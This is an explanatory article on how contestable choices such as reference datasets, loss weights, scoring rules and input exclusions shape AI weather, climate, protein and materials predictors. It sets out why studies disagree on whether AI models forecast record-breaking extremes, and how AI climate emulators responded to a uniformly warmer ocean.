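# Contestable modelling choices in AI systems used for scientific prediction

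## What are these AI predictors, and where do choices enter them?

AI systems for scientific prediction are computer models that learn from past data to estimate things scientists would otherwise have to measure, or calculate with a lot of computing power, such as next week's weather, the climate of coming decades, the shape of a protein or the stability of a crystal. Several weather services now run such models every day. The people who build them must make many decisions that can't be settled by the data alone. A decision is a contestable choice if competent people could reasonably make it differently, and doing so would change the model's predictions or its place in a ranking.

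### Four systems

AIFS, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, belongs to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It takes the state of the global atmosphere now and six hours ago and calculates the state six hours ahead (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026, *AIFS Single 1.1.0*). It then repeats the step, using its own output as the new starting point. A ten-day forecast takes about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor. ECMWF put version 2 into service on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026).

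The climate model ACE2.1-ERA5, from the Allen Institute for AI, also moves forward in six-hour steps, but its simulations span decades. It is meant to reproduce the statistics of the weather, such as averages and trends, rather than the weather on a particular day. It is one of eight entries in AIMIP, a comparison of AI climate models that Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) describe in *AIMIP Phase 1*.

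In biology, Evo 2 learned to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence by training on about 9 trillion base pairs (*The time window before biological AI spreads*). It is a foundation model, a large model that developers train once on broad data and that they or others then adapt to many tasks. Adaptation usually means fine-tuning, which *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* describes as further training on a smaller, labelled dataset, for instance to find the regions of DNA that regulate genes.

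The materials example is GNoME, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023. It estimates the energy of a proposed crystal to predict whether the crystal would be stable. The energies it was trained on come from quantum-mechanical calculations rather than laboratory measurements. Those calculations rely on a density functional, an approximate treatment of how electrons interact, and physicists use several different functionals.

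### Training and testing

To train a predictor, developers need a reference product, a dataset they treat as truth. For most AI weather models, this is ECMWF's ERA5. ERA5 is a reanalysis, a gridded reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The physics-based model fills gaps in the observations. For example, instruments did not measure the wind at every height above the Pacific in 1979. Part of ERA5 is therefore model output, and Henn and colleagues acknowledge that observations poorly constrain its rainfall and some of its climate trends.

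The training program gives the model a past state, lets it calculate the next one, and compares the result with the reference. The loss function turns the comparison into a single number, the measure of error that training minimises. In simplified form, many weather models use

loss = sum over all variables of: weight × (prediction − reference)²

The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats the process. The first phase of training for AIFS has 260,000 such steps.

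Because this formula squares the errors, it favours smooth forecasts. Suppose a storm could pass either north or south of a city. A sharp forecast that picks the wrong side is penalised twice, once for missing the storm where it occurred and once for predicting a storm where there was none. As Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the plausible outcomes, which is smoother than any of them.

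Out-of-sample testing, which uses cases that were not in a model's training data, should be used to evaluate these models. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) reports a test of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, on 60 target structures. Of these, 21 were public by the training cut-off, so they may have been in the training data. On one type of processor, the top-ranked prediction succeeded for 70.0% of all targets but only 61.5% of the 39 later ones. On another, the figures were 76.7% and 71.8%. The later targets may also be harder, so the gap is not a reliable measure of memorisation.

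To judge a model's score, researchers compare it with the score of a baseline, a deliberately simple predictor that a complex model should beat. In weather forecasting, the usual baseline is climatology, the average conditions for the time of year. According to Beucler and colleagues, models built for ordinary weather forecasting often do worse than climatology beyond about ten days.

### Emulators and equations

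An emulator is a machine-learning model that reproduces a reconstructed record or the output of a slower simulation. AIFS, ACE2.1-ERA5 and GNoME are emulators in this sense, but Evo 2 is not, because it learned from sequenced DNA. Climate scientists also use the word for simplified physical models, as Schmidt, Benson and colleagues (2026) note in *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?*.

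In a physics-based simulation, modellers write their assumptions as equations, for example that air has momentum, that energy is conserved, and that ice crystals of a given kind fall at a given speed. When the simulation goes wrong, they can look for the equation responsible. *Strategic Governance of AI Models in Earth Science* (Kelp, Arzani and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with AI models, whose developers fix the overall architecture but do not specify the internal representations that form in training. Those representations need not correspond to any physical process, and AIFS, for example, has no line of code for the fall of an ice crystal.

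Emulators still inherit the physical equations indirectly, though, along with their errors. In May 2026, for example, ECMWF upgraded the physics-based model that supplies AIFS with its starting conditions and part of its training data. The upgrade included a change to how the model represents snow on sea ice. AIFS developers had five months of prototype data from the new version to train on. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) scored each version of AIFS against the physics-based analysis it started from, and found that errors in Arctic near-surface temperature were about 30% larger than before. The deterioration was less evident when they scored AIFS against observations, so its apparent size depended on which data they treated as the truth.

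### The points of entry

A contestable choice has defenders on both sides, whereas no one would defend a mistake such as the bug Henn and colleagues report, which froze the random noise during the training of part of one AIMIP model. Weather services have made different choices about training, for example. The developers of AIFS train it on chains of forecasts up to 72 hours long, which improves accuracy at longer range. Göcke, Jacob and colleagues (2026) report in *AICON* that the German weather service tried 24-hour chains for its own model, AICON, but gave them up because they damped small-scale features. Both models are in daily operation. AIFS and GraphCast, an earlier model from Google DeepMind, also give less weight to errors high in the atmosphere. Smith, Pope and colleagues (2026) report in *Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning* that when the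 US weather agency NOAA tested this weighting for its experimental model Nested-EAGLE, it made no difference or reduced skill.

Choices of this kind enter at every stage from the data to the final score.

| Point of entry | What someone has to decide | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference product | Which dataset counts as truth | Göcke and colleagues train AICON on a German reanalysis with a 13 km grid. Most other developers use ERA5, with a grid of about 31 km. |
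| Inputs allowed | What information the model receives | Henn and colleagues barred carbon dioxide from AIMIP models, because a model can use its steady rise as a clock. |
| Treatment of gaps | What stands in for missing values | Sea temperature has no value on land. Henn and colleagues list one model that receives a constant 290 K there and another that receives values interpolated from the sea on either side. |
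| Loss function | Which errors count most | Moldovan and colleagues gave vertical air motion a low weight in AIFS, because ERA5 is inaccurate there. |
| Exclusions | What stays out of the training data | Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect human cells. Predictions on human viruses became weaker, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*. |
| Training and test split | Which cases the model may see before the test | One AIMIP model had trained on 18 months of the ten-year test period, as Henn and colleagues disclose. |
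| Score | What counts as a better model | Chantry and colleagues accepted a slightly larger average error in AIFS version 2 in return for less smoothing. |

Some of these decisions also involve inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one when the two errors have different consequences.

A single choice can have a large effect. To isolate the effect of the reference product, Smith and colleagues built a twin of Nested-EAGLE with almost the same design, but trained it without the detailed regional data for the United States. They scored both models against measurements from weather instruments. Nested-EAGLE's forecast of near-surface temperature almost four days ahead was about as accurate as the twin's forecast one day ahead. When the team started Nested-EAGLE from the coarser global data, it regained most of its advantage within the first few forecast steps,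 except for errors over high ground. The benefit of the better reference product was therefore in the trained model itself, and examining the inputs alone would not reveal it.

### How a choice becomes hidden

Developers do not always disclose their modelling choices. Kelp and colleagues observe that closed systems come without the model weights and training details needed for an independent evaluation.

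Other choices are in print, but few users will notice them. The 290 K in the table, for example, comes from one sentence in a long description of models. It matters when researchers raise all sea temperatures by 2 or 4 degrees to test the response to a warmer ocean. The values on land stay at 290 K for the model that uses the constant, but rise with the sea for the model that uses interpolated values. The two models therefore receive different inputs in an experiment with the same name.

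Developers also inherit choices when they adopt someone else's dataset or training method. According to *GraphCast-Mamba* (2026), GraphCast's loss function gives a weight of 1 to temperature two metres above the ground, but 0.1 each to surface wind, sea-level pressure and rainfall. *Otter Weather* (2026), which cites GraphCast as a precedent, uses the same ten-to-one ratio between that temperature and the other surface variables. A wind-farm operator might want a different ratio. In biology, *General Multimodal Protein Design Enables DNA-Encoding of Chemistry* (2026) uses the training set described for AlphaFold 3, including its cut-off date of 30 September 2021.

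A predictor can also inherit choices from another predictor. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a protein model trained partly on experimental structures and partly on AlphaFold's predictions. Its developers kept only predictions with a confidence score of at least 70 out of 100. The score is AlphaFold's own estimate of its accuracy, so a wrong prediction that scores high enough is treated as correct in RumiFold's training data. Users of RumiFold therefore also rely on the contestable choices made in building AlphaFold.

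### Underspecification

Such choices can do harm even when a model tests well. The main reason is underspecification, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues describe in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). Underspecification means that several models fit the available data equally well but make different predictions under new conditions. D'Amour and colleagues compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions.

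For example, suppose that whenever input *a* rose by 1 in the past, input *b* and the outcome also rose by 1. Model A predicts outcome = *a*, and model B predicts outcome = *b*. Both fit the past data with zero error. If *a* now rises by 4 while *b* stays the same, model A predicts that the outcome will rise by 4, and model B predicts no change.

These are only the two extremes. Any model of the form outcome = *w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *b* fits the past perfectly, whatever the value of *w*, and predicts a change of 4*w*. Testing on held-back years or collecting a longer record does not help if *a* and *b* moved together in those data too. Choosing between the models requires a case in which *a* and *b* did not move together, or an argument from outside the data, such as a physical law. Removing *b* from the inputs does not solve the problem, because it sets *w* to 1 without evidence for that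 value.

Beucler and colleagues stress that the factors driving climate change varied together over the historical record, so a model may learn correlations that fail when those factors stop varying together. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) describes a related difficulty. The emulator ACE2 reproduced past warming with carbon dioxide among its inputs, but ACE2.1, a modified version without that input, did not properly learn the trend from sea temperature.

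Underspecification can arise even where nobody made a deliberate choice. D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in incidental settings such as the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts off the training. The models did equally well on ordinary tests but performed differently when tested under new conditions. The examples came from image recognition, medicine and language, not weather or materials, but the arithmetic above applies to any field in which the inputs varied together.

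### What is new and what is not

Physics-based models contain contestable choices too. A climate model's grid cells are many kilometres wide, too large to represent individual clouds, so modellers use formulas to approximate the clouds' combined effect. Observations only weakly constrain some of the parameters in these formulas. Modellers tune the model by adjusting those parameters until its output matches selected observations. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2014 survey in which 22 of 23 modelling centres said they tuned their models. Their priorities differed. A group concerned with European climate may care most about heat transport in the North Atlantic, while another may care most about tropical rain clouds. Disclosure was poor, and CMIP5, a major international comparison of climate models, did not require participants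 to document their tuning.

Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020), in *Tuning the MPI-ESM1.2 Global Climate Model*, give an unusually frank account of adjusting a model to match past warming. After their institute corrected programming errors, the model's climate sensitivity (its eventual warming after carbon dioxide doubles) was about 7 °C, which would have produced far more warming in the twentieth century than thermometers recorded. The team aimed for 3 °C and reached about 2.8 °C, mainly by changing how strongly shallow clouds mix with the air around them. The finished model matches past warming very well, but the match is weak evidence that the model is right, because the team aimed for it. They also describe a physical version of the two-input problem. A model with low sensitivity and weak cooling from air pollution can fit past warming, and so can one with high sensitivity and strong cooling,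 but the two predict different warming in a future with more carbon dioxide and cleaner air.

Contestable choices and underspecification both existed before AI, but AI adds another layer of choices. An emulator trained on ERA5 depends on the judgments behind a physics-based model, as well as its developers' own judgments about inputs, weights and scores. The result is also harder to inspect. Mauritsen and Roeckner could name the cloud parameter they changed and explain its effect, whereas a loss weight affects millions of numbers that have no individual meaning. With foundation models, the consequences can extend to new uses. Kelp and colleagues give the example of Aurora, a Microsoft model that developers have adapted from weather to air pollution. It forecasts individual pollutants well for up to five days but does not preserve the chemical relationship between nitrogen oxides and ozone.

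AI makes the choices easier to study in one respect. Fully measuring climate sensitivity in a physics-based model takes weeks to months, so Mauritsen and Roeckner relied on an approximation that ran overnight. Training AIFS takes about three days. Its developers can change one decision, retrain the model and measure the difference, but this requires the data, the code and a supercomputer, so someone who receives only the finished model can't do it.

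## Why do studies disagree about whether AI weather models can forecast record-breaking extremes?

In April 2026, a team led by Zhongwei Zhang reported that a physics-based model forecasts record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than leading AI models. By October, two other teams had found that AI models did better on record heat, and Zhang had co-written a paper showing that the models' ranking depends on the score used. All of these teams drew on WeatherBench 2, a public archive of forecasts. Most of the disagreement comes from three contestable choices: what a forecast represents, which cases the score includes, and which dataset is treated as the truth.

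### What a single forecast represents

Suppose that, on today's evidence, next Tuesday's highest temperature has a 90% chance of being 38 °C and a 10% chance of being 44 °C. The local record is 42 °C. A model that must give one number, and that minimises expected squared error, gives the average of the two outcomes:

0.9 × 38 °C + 0.1 × 44 °C = 38.6 °C

The expected squared error is 3.24 for a forecast of 38.6 °C, 3.6 for 38 °C and 32.4 for 44 °C. The best forecast is therefore 38.6 °C, a temperature that cannot occur in the example, and it does not show the one-in-ten chance of a record. This forecast would exceed 42 °C only if the chance of 44 °C rose above two thirds. A model trained on absolute error would instead predict the median, which stays at 38 °C until the chance of 44 °C exceeds one half.

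The 38.6 °C forecast is a conditional mean, the average of the outcomes possible given the current state of the atmosphere. Most AI models that issue a single, or deterministic, forecast are trained to predict this mean or the median. HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, is also deterministic, but it simulates one course the weather could take, so in the example it would show either 38 °C or 44 °C.

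A probabilistic forecast covers the range of possible outcomes. It is usually an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting conditions or in the model itself. If there is a 10% chance of a record 44 °C, about five members of a good 50-member ensemble would reach that temperature, and a user could estimate the chance from that share.

### The evidence for physics-based models

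In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared HRES with three deterministic AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. They found the most extreme ERA5 values from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month in every land grid cell outside Antarctica, and counted any value beyond these in the test years, 2018 and 2020, as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each cell and time counts separately, so one heatwave can produce thousands of records.

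Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks), and all three AI models had smaller wind errors. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had the smallest errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was greatest in the first few days.

The AI models also forecast too few records and underestimated the ones that occurred. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues inferred that the models behave as if their forecasts were capped near the most extreme value in their training data. They argue that physics-based models have no such cap because their equations also hold outside the range of past weather.

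Public accounts described the result broadly, although the tests covered only deterministic AI models. *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) reported that AI models cannot forecast record-breaking weather as well as traditional ones. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events. The paper suggests that probabilistic AI models probably have similar trouble, because they learn from the same ERA5 data, but it does not test them. According to Physics World, the team has since begun testing them.

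### How the score changes the ranking

The errors on records come only from cases in which a record occurred. In the example, that rule would discard nine days out of ten and keep only the day that reached 44 °C, so a forecaster who predicted 44 °C every day would get a perfect score. A score restricted to observed extremes rewards forecasting extremes whether or not they are likely, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

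Tobias Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) then tested how much this matters by applying several scores to the same forecasts in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* The outcome-weighted squared error averages the squared error only over cases where a record was observed. The threshold-weighted squared error covers all cases but ignores the error when neither the forecast nor the observation breaks the record.

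To write them down, let *f* be the forecast minus the record and *o* the outcome minus the record. A positive value means a broken record. (For cold records, both signs change.)

| Case | Outcome-weighted penalty | Threshold-weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hit: record forecast and observed | (*f* − *o*)² | (*f* − *o*)² |
| Miss: record observed but not forecast | (*f* − *o*)² | *o*² |
| False alarm: record forecast but not observed | outside the average | *f*² − 2*fo* |
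| No record forecast or observed | outside the average | 0 |

The threshold-weighted score penalises false alarms more than misses. If the forecast is 1 degree below the record and the outcome is 1 degree above it, the penalty is 1. If the forecast is 1 degree above and the outcome is 1 degree below, *o* is −1 and the penalty is 1 + 2 = 3. This ratio follows mathematically from using a score that still rewards forecasts of the mean, and does not reflect how much harm either error does to the people affected.

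The example with a record of 42 °C shows how far the scores can diverge. Lower is better in every column.

| Forecast | Ordinary squared error | Outcome-weighted | Threshold-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 38.6 °C | 3.24 | 29.16 | 0.40 |
| Always 44 °C | 32.40 | 0 | 18.00 |
| 38 °C or 44 °C, drawn at random with the true chances | 6.48 | 32.40 | 2.16 |

The random draw is an idealised version of a single physics-based run, and it is less accurate than the conditional mean even on record days. Avoiding averaging therefore cannot be the only reason a physics-based model forecasts records better. The model must also be biased towards extremes, or use information about the coming weather that is missing from the averaged forecast.

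HRES does lean towards forecasting extremes for heat. Biegert and colleagues compared it with versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora adapted for operational use, using forecasts from 2022 for one to ten days ahead. All four models started from the same analysis, ECMWF's estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, and their forecasts were checked against the same series of analyses.

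| Model | Heat records missed | False alarms among forecasts of a heat record | Heat records forecast per record observed | Wind records missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 91% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 90% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 96% |

HRES correctly forecasts more heat records than the AI models, but it also forecasts many that never happen. The outcome-weighted score leaves out these false alarms, and HRES generally came first on it for heat, cold and wind, as it had in April. The threshold-weighted score counts them, and they made up 86% of the HRES penalty for heat. On that score, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times, and Aurora generally came first.

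The outcome-weighted score favours a model that forecasts too many extremes, and the threshold-weighted score favours a model trained to predict the mean. A flood agency that would rather have three false alarms than one miss could reasonably reject both scores.

Zhang and colleagues had anticipated this objection and also plotted precision (the share of forecast records that occurred) against recall (the share of observed records that the model forecast), which accounts for false alarms. HRES did better on this test too. In another check, they used only cases in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast had forecast a record, and HRES again had smaller errors. These checks deal with the forecaster's dilemma, but their results still depend on the dataset used as the truth.

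The evidence for an implicit cap is weaker than it looks. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a perfect conditional-mean forecast underestimates extremes, and by more as the extremes get larger. In the example, a forecast of 38.6 °C is 4.4 degrees too low if the outcome is 43 °C, and 7.4 degrees too low if it is 46 °C. The training method would therefore be expected to produce growing underestimates with or without a cap. However, this argument does not explain why HRES showed much less of this growth in the April tests.

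### What the forecasts know

A forecast can be too cautious and still be informative. If a forecaster has seen a model predict 38.6 °C many times, and one in ten of those days reached 44 °C, they can treat the same prediction as a 10% chance of a record. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, June 2026) used this idea to compare models. For each model, grid point and lead time, it replaced every forecast value with a distribution of outcomes fitted to that model's own forecasts and the outcomes that followed. The only constraint was that a higher forecast must not give a lower distribution. It then scored the part of each distribution beyond the existing record.

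This procedure removes a model's tendency to forecast too high or too low but keeps the information in its forecasts. The team tested forecasts from 2020 for temperature, wind, air pressure and rainfall, using ERA5 as the truth. GraphCast beat HRES on every variable, type of record and lead time. Results were broadly consistent when the team used ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth, for the models and variables in both comparisons.

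The method measures potential performance, because the team fitted the distributions to the same year it scored, which is impossible in a real forecast. When the team instead fitted the distributions for Pangu-Weather and HRES to 2018 and 2019 and scored 2020, the two models' ranking stayed largely the same for moderately rare events, but the gap between potential and achieved scores generally widened for rarer ones.

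In the October comparison, HRES did better on the same kind of test at short lead times, but not consistently at longer ones. The models' forecasts contained roughly similar amounts of information about records, except for Pangu-Weather's, which contained the least. At short lead times, HRES forecasts may therefore contain information that the AI forecasts lack, although the comparison judged all forecasts against an analysis closely tied to HRES.

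### Ensembles

Weather services generally base their warnings on ensembles, which are simpler to compare because AI and physics-based ensembles produce the same kind of forecast. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, over land in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records exceeded the forecast of every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen.

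During the July 2022 heatwave, for example, London broke its record for the month on 19 July. In the physics-based forecasts issued 36 and 12 hours ahead, no ensemble member reached the temperature in ECMWF's analysis, whereas the AI ensembles, particularly WeatherGen, gave substantial probability to values near it.

These shares count only observed records, so the forecaster's dilemma applies to them too. An extremely wide ensemble would contain every record. Wessel and colleagues also tested the physics-based ensemble after a standard statistical correction, and the share of records above all members fell to 9–16%, as low as for WeatherNext 2. But this was partly because the corrected ensemble overestimated the risk of records, which occurred only 0.72 times as often as its probabilities implied.

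A better test is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In the example, a forecaster who always gives a 10% chance of a record has an expected score of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. Always giving 0% scores 0.10, and always giving 100% scores 0.90. Forecasting the true probability gives the lowest expected score, so exaggerating the chance of a record makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

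In forecasts of heat records three days ahead, the Brier score was 24% better for WeatherNext 2 than for the physics-based ensemble, 21% better for WeatherGen and 14% better for the statistical correction. WeatherNext 2's probabilities were also close to the observed frequency. Records occurred 0.97 times as often as its probabilities implied, compared with 1.48 times for the uncorrected physics-based ensemble.

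Van Velthoven and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They tested four AI ensembles on a coarser grid, with ERA5 as the truth and records from 1979 to 2021. Their main score compares the forecast distribution with the outcome only for values beyond the record. On this score, the four AI systems beat the physics-based ensemble by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold two days ahead. At ten days, the margins shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold.

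They then examined which cases produced the improvement. For WeatherNext 2's two-day forecasts, about 99% of the gain on heat came from cases without a record, where it assigned lower probability to records that never happened. When records did occur, a score of its full forecast distribution was 3% worse than that of the physics-based ensemble. The other three systems gained from both kinds of case. Fewer false alarms are a benefit, but a user who wants to know whether the system will forecast the next record needs both figures.

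Some AI ensembles perform worse than these. Some developers build an ensemble by running a deterministic model many times from slightly altered starting conditions. Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, did this with FuXi, GraphCast and SFNO, using four methods of altering the starting conditions. The resulting 50-member ensembles came closer to ECMWF's physics-based ensemble but matched neither it nor an AI ensemble trained to be probabilistic. The choice of model mattered more than the method of altering the starting conditions.

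### Which data count as the truth

ERA5 and the HRES analysis often differ on whether a record was broken. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Many of the unmatched records were on similar days and in nearby cells. The HRES analysis had many more extremes in mountains and along coasts, where its finer grid shows detail that ERA5 smooths out.

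Wessel and colleagues obtained the results above by scoring forecasts against the HRES analysis, which was also used for the final stage of the operational AI ensembles' training. When the forecasts were scored against ERA5 instead, these ensembles no longer had a consistent advantage on heat records. They still did better than the physics-based ensemble at noon UTC, but had worse Brier scores at midnight UTC. Much of the loss came from records that appear only in the HRES analysis. The AI ensembles had given these records a high probability, which counts as a success against the HRES analysis but a false alarm against ERA5.

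On forecasts for 2020, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when tested against ERA5, but was the worst of all the models when tested against the HRES analysis. Testing a model against the reference dataset it was trained on therefore rewards it for reproducing that dataset's peculiarities.

Results for deterministic forecasts depend just as strongly on the dataset used to measure errors. Van Velthoven and colleagues evaluated two-day forecasts of the heat and cold records found in ERA5 for 2020, changing only the verification dataset. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi all had smaller errors than HRES against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors against its own analysis.

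For the April result, Zhang and colleagues followed common practice in their main comparison, scoring the AI models against ERA5 but scoring HRES against its own analysis. Using separate datasets is meant to avoid penalising a model for systematic differences between the two reconstructions, but it leaves no common standard for the size of an error. They also checked the result by scoring all the models against the HRES analysis, which favours HRES.

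Weather stations offer a more independent test because neither AI ensemble trained on them directly, although both reconstructions use their measurements. Wessel and colleagues used 5,778 stations and defined records from each station's own history. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for heat records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%. About half of the station records (50–52%) were higher than every member's forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. The AI ensembles still performed better, but their advantage was much smaller than when they were scored against the HRES analysis.

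### Learning extremes from other regions

Weather that breaks a record in one place may be ordinary in another, so a global model's training data may include similar events from elsewhere. The storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 is the best-studied case. In ERA5, the area around the city received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, while the highest value there in the training data was 33 mm. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that GraphCast predicted 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. FuXi predicted the timing and location correctly, but its five-day forecast stayed below 33 mm.

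Sun and colleagues distinguish two explanations for such a success. The model may learn from weaker storms in the same place and extend the pattern (extrapolation), or it may learn from equally strong storms of the same kind elsewhere (translocation). They found many storms in the training data, between 20° and 50° north, with the same structure as the Dubai storm and at least as much rain. They also found that inputs from as far away as the eastern Atlantic and the eastern Pacific affect GraphCast's six-hour rainfall forecast for Dubai. These findings fit translocation, but proving it would require retraining GraphCast without the similar storms, which the team considered too expensive.

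Some of the same researchers had run that kind of experiment on a different model, FourCastNet. They removed all category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from its training data, and the retrained model could not extend what it had learned from weaker storms to forecast category 5 storms. When they removed these storms from only one ocean basin, the model still had some skill at forecasting category 5 storms there, because it could transfer what it had learned from other basins.

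The benchmarks of record heat, cold and wind define records locally, so they do not distinguish between the two explanations. A model that does well on them can forecast weather that is new to a place, but it may still fail on weather that is new to the planet. GraphCast had trouble even with rare events of a kind found in its training data. It underestimated the heaviest rainfall totals, all above 90 mm in 12 hours, from Northern Hemisphere storms in its test years.

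### What holds under every protocol

Deterministic AI models forecast fewer records than occur, and this finding does not depend on the score because it is a count. Zhang and colleagues found this shortfall for 2018 and 2020, and Biegert and colleagues found it for 2022, when the three AI models missed between 65% and 96% of records, depending on the model and the type of record. Someone who waits for a single AI forecast to predict a record before acting will usually wait too long.

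Researchers have checked forecasts of record heat against three reference datasets: ERA5, the HRES analysis and weather station observations. At least one AI ensemble beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on each of them. These results are enough to reject the general claim that AI cannot forecast record heat, but no single AI ensemble has won under every protocol, and nearly all the evidence comes from 2022. For record cold, two of the four ensembles that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested beat ECMWF's against both ERA5 and the HRES analysis, but no team has yet repeated the comparison with station observations.

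It is still unclear whether AI or physics-based models forecast record winds better. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that HRES, a physics-based model, had smaller errors than the deterministic AI models on observed wind records, whichever dataset they used to pick the records or measure the errors. When they used only wind records that both models had forecast, the AI models did better against ERA5. Three of the four AI ensembles beat the physics-based ensemble at the record threshold, by 16–19% two days ahead, while the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. Two of those three lost their advantage for the most extreme winds ten days ahead.

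Rainfall forecasts are harder to judge because the reference data are less reliable. Zhang and colleagues excluded rainfall because ERA5's rainfall data have regional biases. GraphCast's good result for record rainfall in June came from a comparison with the same ERA5 data, after recalibration. Almeida and colleagues found that AI models capture temperature extremes better than heavy rain.

The evidence is also limited for records broken by a very wide margin. Van Velthoven and colleagues examined heat that exceeded the old record by more than two standard deviations, based on how that month's peak temperature varies from year to year at that location. The AI ensembles led by 55–62% two days ahead, their largest advantage in the study. But only 28 combinations of grid cell and time in 2022 met this threshold, some of them probably from the same heatwave, and most of the improvement again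 came from cases in which no such record occurred.

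## Can a climate emulator match the past and still respond wrongly to warming?

Yes, it can. In 2026, eight AI climate models reproduced most features of the recent climate about as well as a physics-based model. When their developers reran them with a uniformly warmer ocean, the results diverged widely, and three of the models simulated cooler land, which is physically implausible.

These models are the entries in AIMIP, the AI Model Intercomparison Project, whose design and first results Henn and colleagues published in May 2026. Two contestable choices could have affected the results. The organisers barred carbon dioxide as an input, and each developer had to decide what to give a model as "sea temperature" over land.

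### The AIMIP experiment

AIMIP copies a test that climate scientists have applied to physics-based models since 1989. Each model is given the observed sea-surface temperature and sea ice for each month and calculates the atmosphere above them. All the models therefore have the same El Niños (periodic warmings of the tropical Pacific) in the same years, although daily weather differs between runs.

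Under the rules, developers trained their models only on ERA5 data for 1979–2014 and ran them from late 1978 to the end of 2024, so the last ten years serve as an out-of-sample test. They ran each model five times to show how much its results vary by chance. Two models are versions of Google's NeuralGCM, a hybrid that uses physical equations for large-scale air movements and a neural network for the rest. The other six use neural networks throughout.

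The developers then repeated the runs with the ocean 2 °C and 4 °C warmer everywhere. No observations exist for such a world, so Henn and colleagues compared the 4 °C results with those of GFDL-CM4, a physics-based model from NOAA. In CM4, the air over the ocean warms about as much as the water, and the land warms more.

On the historical climate, most of the AI models had smaller average errors than CM4. The comparison favours them because they were trained on the same reference product used to score them, while CM4 was not tuned to match it. The AI models also reproduced the atmosphere's response to El Niño well, but ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3 (from NVIDIA) and MD-1.5 (from the University of Maryland) all warmed too little in 2015–2024.

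With a warmer ocean, NeuralGCM and DLESyM, a model from the University of Washington and NVIDIA, came fairly close to CM4. ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen, from a team that includes the French institute INRIA, warmed the land but no more than the ocean. ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5 warmed the air over the ocean too little and cooled the land. The same three models had lagged behind ERA5 in the test decade, so their trends in those years were some indication that they would respond wrongly to a warmer ocean.

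### Leaving out carbon dioxide

Experience with earlier emulators led Henn and colleagues to exclude carbon dioxide as an input, because a model can use its concentration to identify the year. In 1997, for example, the concentration was about 363 parts per million and a very strong El Niño began. A model could learn to associate 363 parts per million with that year's unusual weather, instead of learning how a warm Pacific produces such weather. This would improve its score on the training years but would not help it predict any other year.

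Other scientists could reasonably have kept carbon dioxide in. The original 1989 test also left it out, but comparisons of physics-based models now normally include it. Henn and colleagues acknowledge that leaving it out does not solve the underlying problem. The ocean warmed as greenhouse gases increased, so a model can still learn to link the effects of the gases to sea temperature, whether or not the ocean caused them.

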